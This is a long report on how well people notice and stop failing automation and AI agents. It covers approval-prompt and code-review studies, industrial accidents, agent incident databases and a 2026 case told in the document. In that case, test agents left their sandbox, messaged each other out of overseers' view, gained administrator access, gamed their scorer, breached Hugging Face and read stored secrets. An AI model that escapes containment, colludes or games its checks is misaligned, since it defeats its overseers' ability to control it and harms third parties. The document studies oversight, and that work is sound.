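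Among people whose program stayed equally reliable throughout, the level of reliability made no significant difference. Those whose program missed seven faults in every block did no better than those whose program missed two. This comparison therefore doesn't show that more reliable machines make people more complacent. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form an early opinion of a machine that always performs equally well, and then stop revising it.

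Having other work to do also affected how well people noticed failures. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the program's reliability varied. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also links complacency to manual tasks that compete for the operator's attention. People who use agents usually have such competing tasks, since the point of an agent is to let them do something else.

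*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why better automation leaves its supervisors less prepared to step in. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring an automatic plant may no longer be good at running it by hand. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who has to step in suddenly has no time for that. By then something has gone wrong, and running the plant takes more skill than usual.

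Bainbridge also noted that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person can, then asks a person to make sure the decisions are right. She called this "an impossible task". At best, the person can judge whether the results look acceptable.

The most successful systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to intervene in them. Bainbridge also noted a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. She based these arguments on earlier research and industrial practice, not on an experiment of her own. But programmers are beginning to describe something similar. In a 2026 study of coding agents by Dissanayake and colleagues, one interviewee said her skills were "getting rusty" because AI now generated all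 her code.

### Approving actions one at a time

With approval prompts, people don't have to watch an AI system continuously. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people use these prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

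The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the commands to the classifier behind its auto mode, an AI model that checks an agent's actions in place of a person. It blocked 937, or 89%. The published totals give the full breakdown:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

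If the testers and the classifier had both checked every command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The testers would have added little to the classifier, partly because they tended to miss the same commands. They caught about 15% of the commands it blocked, but only 5%, or six commands, of those it let through. Six cases are too few to measure this overlap precisely, but they show why a company can't assume that a human reviewer will catch what its software misses.

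About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may well explain the difference, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who had answered 50 prompts by then may have been clicking through quickly from the start. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, since about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

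Anthropic published no false alarm rate for the testers, so their sensitivity can only be roughly estimated. If they refused harmless commands about as often as Claude Code's users refuse prompts in general, which is 3% of the time, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their c about 1.5. By comparison, the operator in the earlier example, who caught 15 failures out of 20, had a d′ of 2.3 and a c of 0.5. On this assumption, the testers were worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones and more reluctant to refuse anything.

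Under the same assumptions, such a reviewer's hits would save roughly 82 and her false alarms would lose roughly 294 in the earlier example of 1,000 actions with 20 failures. She would be worth consulting only if failures were more common or did much more harm.

The 13.6% hit rate may not apply to people in general. Anthropic sells the product that the comparison favours, and it published the result while announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no files or customers to lose. An engineer working on her company's main database would presumably read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

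Usage records also suggest that people pay little attention to these prompts. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but this is weak evidence on its own, because most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. They seem to engage more with plans, which describe the whole task and which they are likely to have opinions about. But many rejections may only mean that the user preferred another approach, so the figure doesn't show whether people would notice a dangerous plan.

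A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

### Checking finished work

Many users let an agent finish and then check the result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this by giving 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each, in two rounds of three. A coding agent wrote the code, and the participants could read it, edit it, run it with their own inputs or question the agent. Before handing in each task, they had to run a set of automatic checks and get a pass. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

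In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, visibly failed the checks in another, and in the third had a silent defect, a mistake that the checks did not catch. In one task with a silent defect, the code was supposed to add up a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

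Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in all 71:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks and missed the defect | 6 |
| Made only general checks and missed the defect | 23 |
| Tested for some other problem and missed the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
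| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 39 of the tasks, the participant never recognised the defect, and the table divides these tasks by cause. In 6, the participant did no more than the required checks. In 28, the participant looked further but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. In 5, the participant had the evidence but misread it. The general checks included rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its own code.

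Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked, compared with their own usual rating, were a better guide. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and left another rated their checking almost a point higher, on average, for the one they fixed. An employer deciding which work needs a second look might therefore learn more by asking people how thoroughly they checked it than by asking how sure they are.

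Participants also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so this doesn't prove that slower checking finds more defects.

### When people don't look

Most of the misses in this experiment came from people who had made extra checks, but the setting probably encouraged checking, since participants had nothing else to do and wore glasses that recorded where they looked. In interviews before the experiment, people described paying less attention in ordinary use. One watched YouTube while his agent worked, and another checked only a few functions in the code. In another experiment, reported in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people supervised web agents on pages with manipulative designs, such as boxes ticked in advance.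 Their oversight helped the agents avoid more of the traps, but their attention narrowed and their mental workload rose.

The approval-prompt study suggests that sending people fewer prompts would not solve the problem on its own. If fatigue caused the entire fall in reviewers' hit rate from 17% to 5%, keeping them fresh would roughly triple the rate, but they would still miss most dangerous commands.

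A larger gain may come from letting software make most of the decisions. From May to June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This was not a controlled experiment. Auto mode was optional at the time, so the two groups may have included different users and tasks. A model also graded the harm.

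The classifier doesn't fully replace a person either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and also blocked a few harmless actions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its study did not measure how well a careful expert would do this.

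Training can help people notice a system's failures if the system fails during the training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with an automatic system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some of them saw the system miss faults, while the others were only told that it might. The first group later relied less on the alarms and overlooked fewer faults that set off no alarm. The EU's AI Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, and this result suggests that a warning alone is less effective than practice with a system that fails.

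The lesson may not last. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a single success from the agent undoes most of the benefit, and an employer would have to repeat the practice often.

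The older research also gives some support to practice with planted failures. People who trained with frequent signals later noticed more of them, even when the signals had become rare. But Bainbridge warned against making a working computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A simulator avoids that problem, and so would planted cases in a reviewer's queue, if the staff knew that some cases were tests but not which ones.

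### When the checks can't expose the failure

When participants missed a defect, it was usually because their checks could not have exposed it, so more checks of the same kind would not have helped. Running the supplied billing example repeatedly, for instance, would have revealed nothing about refunds.

Knowledge of the subject seems to help people choose better checks. In the same experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern is consistent with Bainbridge's view that a good supervisor needs to know the work. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. By the same reasoning, a clinic would do better to assign the review to someone who knows its patients than to someone who has used many agents.

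Feedback may also help. After the first round, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, and some learned that they had handed in faulty code. In the second round, they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They made extra checks about as often as before, in about 91% of tasks compared with 92% in the first round. But they produced evidence of the defect in 57% of tasks, up from 42%, and recognised it in 54%, up from 31%. One participant said that the results made him suspect "a trap in the questions". That kind of suspicion may not carry over to ordinary work, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tasks.

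*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better display would put the right evidence in front of everyone, whatever their experience. It reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, searches the web and carries out tasks in a browser, and shows its user a long record of its steps with screenshots.

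In the first study, participants used the agent without modifications. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the child price and estimated it. Only three of the participants noticed.

In the second study, the researchers compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. A flowchart showed the steps in order. A short text linked each statement to a screenshot. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as whether the family lived in Washington State. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each design had its own set of questions, which may explain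 some of the difference.

For the final study, the researchers built the specification into the full record and added highlights and links. Each participant judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one, and half of each set were wrong. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. Their overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% (35 of 48 judgements) to 77% (37 of 48).

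The new display was clearer and faster, but participants did not notice more errors with it. The averages in the paper imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. The small gain of two correct judgements came from right answers, because participants wrongly rejected two of these with the ordinary display and none with the new one. In signal detection terms, the new display reduced false alarms without changing the hit rate. A study of 12 people could easily miss a moderate improvement, and participants could also use the web to do the task themselves, which may have evened out the results.

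One reason may be that the display relied on the agent's own account. The researchers wrote the notes by hand from the agent's record, so if the record wrongly listed a requirement as met, the display did too. Participants also wanted to know what the agent had not done, such as which sources it had never consulted, and a list of its steps can't show that.

Dissanayake and colleagues propose that tools should instead show users which requirements the automatic checks have left untested. They have not yet tested this idea. In the clinic, the receptionist might see a note that nobody had compared first names before the agent deleted a record, and would at least know where to look.

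### When people misread what they see

People sometimes miss a failure even when they have evidence of it. In 5 of the 35 tasks where participants produced evidence of the silent defect, they did not realise what it meant. Participants in the display studies made similar mistakes. In one pizza order, the agent logged that it had added three items to the cart. The participant read the log and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

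People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. They might have taken the same steps themselves, so they did not ask whether the agent had carried them out properly. The new display may have made this worse. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the rows of green ticks contributed. An operator who is sure that nothing is wrong has less reason to stop the agent or ask a colleague to look.

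There is less evidence on how to prevent misreading than on how to prevent the other causes. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, training with missed faults made people more alert to missing alarms but no less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Training with wrong diagnoses might help, but the experiment did not test that. Feedback is more promising. Participants in the coding study misread or overlooked evidence they had produced in 4 of 15 tasks in the first round, but in only 1 of 20 in the second. These numbers are small, and the participants had also had more practice by the second round.

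Automated reviewers can misread evidence too. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Another approach is to make the evidence hard to misread. Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously", because a system that compensates for a developing fault can hide the fault until nobody can control it. Participants in the coding study readily identified the visible failures, which had a failed check and a comment explaining the problem. But the billing code passed its checks because none of them covered refunds.

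## Accidents in which a person could have stopped the system

In the experiments, researchers planted the failures and nobody was hurt. Accident investigators study failures that caused real harm, and they can often establish what signs a system showed, who saw them and how long each step took. Some of the most detailed investigations concern a share-trading program, a self-driving test car and an airliner.

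### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US shares, lost more than $460 million because its software kept buying and selling shares that no customer had ordered. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the fault to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

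Knight's router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. An old function called Power Peg kept sending these smaller orders until a counter showed that the customer's order had been filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program without retesting Power Peg, which now had nothing to make it stop sending orders.

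In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router that reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, which had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require anyone to check the work. The flag now started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

The first signs were 97 emails that an internal system sent to staff from about 8:01 a.m., which named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. The runaway trading began only after the market opened at 9:30, so anyone who had understood one of the emails before then could have prevented the whole loss.

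Over about the next 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it did not own.

This time, as the market opened, senior staff noticed a large volume of positions building up in an account for trades that the system couldn't match to an order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen didn't show limits or raise alerts, and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where these positions were coming from.

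They tried to find the cause while the router went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, presumably because they suspected the latest change. The flag then started Power Peg on those servers too. The fault was in the previous version, so returning to it, which is often a sensible way to undo a bad change, made the problem worse.

Disconnecting the router would have stopped the faulty orders whatever was causing them. But Knight's staff had no procedure for incidents like this one, and the SEC concluded that they needed "clear guidance" on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so disconnecting five minutes after the opening would have limited it to roughly $50 million. A needless disconnection would have lost Knight some ordinary business, but the potential trading loss was so much larger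 that even a modest suspicion would have justified disconnecting.

The failure would have been harder for an exchange to recognise than for Knight. Markets Media reported doubts about whether exchanges could operate their own kill switches, since a malfunctioning program can look like one that simply has many orders to send. Knight could have compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it, and the SEC faulted it for having no such control. Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

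### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel, ready in principle to take over. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera:

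| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Had not yet registered the woman | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Registered the woman and classed her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classed her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classed her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer round her | Still looking down |
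| 1.2 | Classed her as a bicycle in the car's path and recognised an emergency | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the driver took over | Began to steer |

The software detected the woman 4.4 seconds before it identified the danger. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking into the car's path.

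Uber had deliberately added a further delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. When the software recognised an emergency that called for hard braking, it waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the driver could take over. It gave no warning during that second because Uber expected the driver to see the hazard herself. By the end of the second, the braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

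Nothing blocked the driver's view of the woman, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond. But the driver was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip, and she looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads.

An earlier alert might not have been enough. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software had sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and the driver took control three seconds later. By the NTSB's figures, she had to brake hard at least 2.1 seconds before impact to stop in time. With another three-second delay, she would have needed an alert 5.1 seconds before impact, only half a second after the software first detected the woman. At that point the software did not place the woman in the car's path, and alerts for every such object would have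 been almost constant. The driver might have reacted faster in an emergency, but an alert leaves little time for someone who is not already watching the road.

Uber's system disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever it was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

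The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to monitor a machine less closely than it needs. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB also argued that the better an automatic system works, the more complacent its operator is likely to become, although the 1993 flight-simulation experiment found no significant difference in complacency between its two levels of reliability.

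Uber's supervision of its drivers contributed to the crash. About five months earlier, the company went from two people in each car to one, after a new tablet made it easier to record events during a drive. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining driver more to do and removed someone who might have spotted a hazard or reminded her to watch the road. Supervisors rarely looked at the video from inside the cars, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's video before the crash.

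When Uber resumed testing, it put a second person back in the car. It also installed a camera system that sends an alert to the car and a report to a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds. A lapse of attention is far easier to recognise than an error in the software's decisions, and it can occur well before any hazard.

### A crew that stopped the system in time

On 28 October 2018, the crew of a Lion Air flight from Bali to Jakarta switched off an automatic system that was endangering their aircraft. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, a surface on the tail. A faulty sensor made it do so repeatedly. According to the Indonesian investigators' findings, as reproduced by AirInsight, the crew "eventually observed and recognized" that the stabiliser was moving without their command. They moved two cutout switches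 to stop it, then controlled the stabiliser with a hand-turned wheel.

The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft and encountered the same fault. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* recounts that they tried to counter MCAS but did not use the switches. The crash killed all 189 people on board. A retired American accident investigator told Fortune (2018) that he wanted to know why one crew had coped and the next had not.

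One difference was a third pilot, who was in the cockpit's spare seat on the first flight and helped the crew regain control, PBS reported. He may have had more attention to spare than the two people struggling to fly the aircraft. Comparing two flights can't establish that he made the difference, and the official report listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). But the case gives some support to the NTSB's concern about removing the second person from Uber's cars.

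Even the crew that succeeded found the malfunction hard to recognise. The investigators found that nothing in the cockpit immediately connected the stabiliser's movement with the procedure for stopping it. Boeing had assumed that crews would respond correctly to such a malfunction within three seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

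The successful stop also went almost unrecorded. After landing, the captain listed three problems in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser or the cutout switches, which the crew had returned to their normal position, FlightGlobal reported. Maintenance engineers therefore lacked information that might have led them to the fault before the next crew took off. Few people would have heard about the first flight if the second had landed safely.

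### Recorded failures of AI agents

For AI agents, public incident databases offer many more cases but much less detail. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 incidents from two of them, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. The two databases held 3,754 records in June 2026, most of them based on media reports. The researchers searched for the names of 98 agent products, for records tagged "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates and excluded 255 that did not involve a real agent, caused no actual failure or harm, or did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it.

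The researchers checked a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records that the search had not picked up, and found that 23 belonged in the study. If that share holds for all 2,775, the search missed roughly 230 incidents, or about a quarter of the total.

Wang and colleagues sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, three of which concern noticing and stopping. They also separated incidents in which a person was involved at each step from those in which the agent worked largely on its own. An incident can count under more than one kind:

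| Kind of failure | All incidents (695) | Person involved at each step (453) | Agent largely on its own (242) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 (22%) | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| The failure was visible, but there was no time to stop it | 60 (9%) | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Someone tried to stop the agent or hand over to a person, and failed | 42 (6%) | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |

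An error in code from Lovable, a tool that builds websites, belongs to the first kind. Its agent wrote an access check backwards, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. The software worked well enough that nothing prompted anyone to look for a fault.

The nine-second deletion of PocketOS's database is an example of the second kind. In another, someone tricked a financial firm's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records with a request that looked like routine administration. The firm's log recorded the export only after the data had left, so the log could help the firm investigate the loss but not prevent it.

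Yue's struggle with her inbox and the case of an Australian telecoms company whose software kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it are examples of the third kind. But Wang and colleagues define "agent" and "stop" broadly, so this group also includes companion chatbots that kept making sexual advances after users told them not to. Not all 42 cases are therefore failures of an emergency stop.

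Unnoticed errors are the largest of the three groups overall, but in cases involving agents that worked largely on their own, failures that moved too fast are more common. The difference could be real, since such an agent can finish a harmful action before anyone looks. Journalists may also be more likely to report the loss of a database in nine seconds than a slow error in a company's records. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the relative sizes of the groups.

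A human check can be bypassed without anyone deciding to remove it. Amazon required two people to approve changes to its live systems. When an engineer asked the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug, the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access and bypassed this requirement, so nobody received an approval prompt. Kiro deleted and rebuilt part of the system, taking a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

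### Why accident reports give no failure rate

We can't work out from any of these records how often people fail to stop a system in time. Suppose one company's agents fail 1,000 times in a year and its staff stop 990 of the failures before they do harm. Another company's agents fail 20 times and its staff stop 10. Each company has ten accidents, so an investigator who sees only the accidents can't tell that the first company's staff stopped 99% of failures and the second's only half.

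Uber's records had the same problem on a small scale. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its managers found 18 safety drivers breaking the rule against using phones, but Uber recorded only the checks that found a violation. Without knowing how many checks found nothing, the NTSB could not have worked out how common the violations were.

Leaving out successful stops makes people look worse at catching failures than they are, but other omissions have the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that public databases rarely include failures that nobody notices. If the clinic never discovers that its agent deleted a twin's record, for example, it has no incident to report. Even serious failures can come to light late. OpenAI disclosed other incidents after the breach at Hugging Face, which *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (Gibson, 2026) calls the best-known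 recent case. Two that OpenAI rated "critical" went undiscovered or undisclosed for months, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), so a count made in the summer would have missed them.

Accident reports also contain little information about false alarms. Knight's 97 emails look like clear warnings to anyone who knows what happened at 9:30. To judge whether staff were careless to ignore them, we would need to know how many similar emails had arrived on ordinary mornings and meant nothing. If there had been thousands, the fault would lie mainly with whoever let a real warning look the same as a meaningless email.

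Wang and colleagues suggest that databases should record how independently an agent was working, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, whether there was a checkpoint, and whether anyone could undo the result. These details would make it easier to see which step failed in each case. To estimate how often such failures happen, organisations would also have to record successful stops, like the one on the flight from Bali, and needless ones. Their records would still omit failures that nobody noticed, which only planted tests or later audits could uncover.

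## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI could have ended the test, but it did not know about the breach until it was over. It later found in its records that some of its staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks before the breach. The incident helped prompt the AI Kill Switch Act.

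The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full ability. It relied on a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some left the sandbox and entered other companies' systems. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

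### From the first sign to the stop

Most of the dates come from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The trouble began during training, when an agent left a note in a shared internal service on 12 May, asking other agents for a file it couldn't find. OpenAI had not intended these agents to communicate, but others found the notes and began to reply. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet without permission. Around that time an internal team noticed an agent using this improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access.

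On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the shared service. The next day, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to the test and found that agents were using the service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required.

The agents then used the service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. Responders who investigated the outage on 5 July discovered that someone had taken administrator control. They took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

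The breach of Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face described an intrusion by AI agents in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, but did not know whose model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI stopped the tests on 19 July because of an alert about its internal network. On 20 July it found that its agents held credentials that Hugging Face had replaced after the attack, which connected the two investigations.

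| Event | Date | Time until the breach began (11 July) | Time until OpenAI began stopping the tests (19 July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team sees forbidden behaviour | About 26 May | 46 days | 54 days |
| Security alert | 27 June | 14 days | 22 days |
| Investigation of the outage | 5 July | 6 days | 14 days |
| Breach begins | 11 July | None | 8 days |

About two weeks passed between the first note and the first known sighting by a person. The stop came almost eight weeks after that sighting, so most of the delay followed someone seeing a sign.

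Hugging Face was much quicker than OpenAI, cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after the breach began, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a review by the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research. Hugging Face had clearer evidence because nobody should have been running unknown commands on its servers, whereas OpenAI's staff were watching agents whose job was to break into software. But Hugging Face could only shut the agents out of its own systems. OpenAI could halt them, but it did not yet know what they had done.

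### Why the warnings did not lead to a stop

OpenAI's staff missed some signs and saw others without understanding them. At least one team had information that did not reach the people who needed it.

| Date | What happened | Kind of miss |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw the message board and forbidden internet access | Known to one team, but not to the leaders who handled the July outage |
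| 26 June | Agents gained administrator control of the shared service | Not seen until 5 July |
| 27 June | Staff investigated an alert and let the test continue | Seen but not understood |
| 5–7 July | Staff found the administrator access, made repairs and restarted testing | Seen but not understood |
| 8–13 July | Agents returned to the internet and attacked Hugging Face | Not seen |
| 16–17 July | OpenAI read about the attack and asked about its own data | Seen but not understood |

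The entry for late May is the least certain. OpenAI has disclosed that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of agents communicating. It has not disclosed whom the May team told, if anyone, or how serious the team thought the matter was.

The responders in June correctly worked out what the agents were doing but misjudged how much it mattered. Suspicious network activity is presumably common in a hacking test, so a real escape looked much like normal work. Even so, a slight suspicion was enough to justify a pause, because a needless pause would have done far less harm than a breach. The responders had identified the message board, but eight days later the leaders dealing with the outage did not know about it.

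OpenAI came closest to preventing the breach in early July. Its staff had found a real intrusion and interrupted the tests, but they treated the problem as a set of flaws in one piece of software. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the agents' message board, but they soon made another. The agents also found other weaknesses, so the repairs did not prevent the kind of relapse after a restart that Arnold and Scheutz had worried about. OpenAI later discovered that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, which The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) calls the most uncomfortable finding. Agents that have learned to do this will probably keep looking for ways out even after engineers fix the known weaknesses.

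Nobody at OpenAI was reading the agents' reasoning during the breach. The company had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were not running on these tests. METR found that the agents aimed almost all their attempts at deception at the test's automatic scorer rather than at people, and some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. Anyone who had read a sample of that reasoning would have had a good chance of recognising the failure.

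*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a New York Times passage reporting that two employees had complained about inadequate monitoring months earlier. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The Times based this on emails it had seen and on employees who spoke anonymously. If the account is right, this warning did reach people with the power to act, and they decided not to.

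The timing may have made things worse, because the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at weekends, when fewer people who knew the tests well were likely to be at work. Most of the breach also took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its own alerts so that a severe one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

OpenAI's two accounts of 26 August differ slightly on how much blame the company accepts. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the accompanying blog post that they "should have".

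### How long the stop took

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and digital keys, and gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research network. Sabin (2026) notes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the secrets included credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. An intruder might be able to use them to interfere with the next alert.

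An instant stop at 12:03 would have prevented most of that day's damage at OpenAI, but it would not have helped Hugging Face, where the breach had ended six days earlier. Those five and a half hours were about 0.4% of the 54 days since the May sighting.

Responders also had to clean up after the test runs were halted. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. On 19 July, a different model in a separate test had found some of what the earlier agents left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping only the agents that had attacked Hugging Face would have left other agents able to do the same.

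By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using the research model's family was shut down. OpenAI says it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it on 25 July. On 29 July, ten days after the stop began, staff found another saved version from the same family and shut that down too. It had been getting little traffic, which may be why they had overlooked it. OpenAI is now building a tool to find and halt tests across the company by type of agent or task, so its responders presumably had no such tool in July.

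### A test made in hindsight

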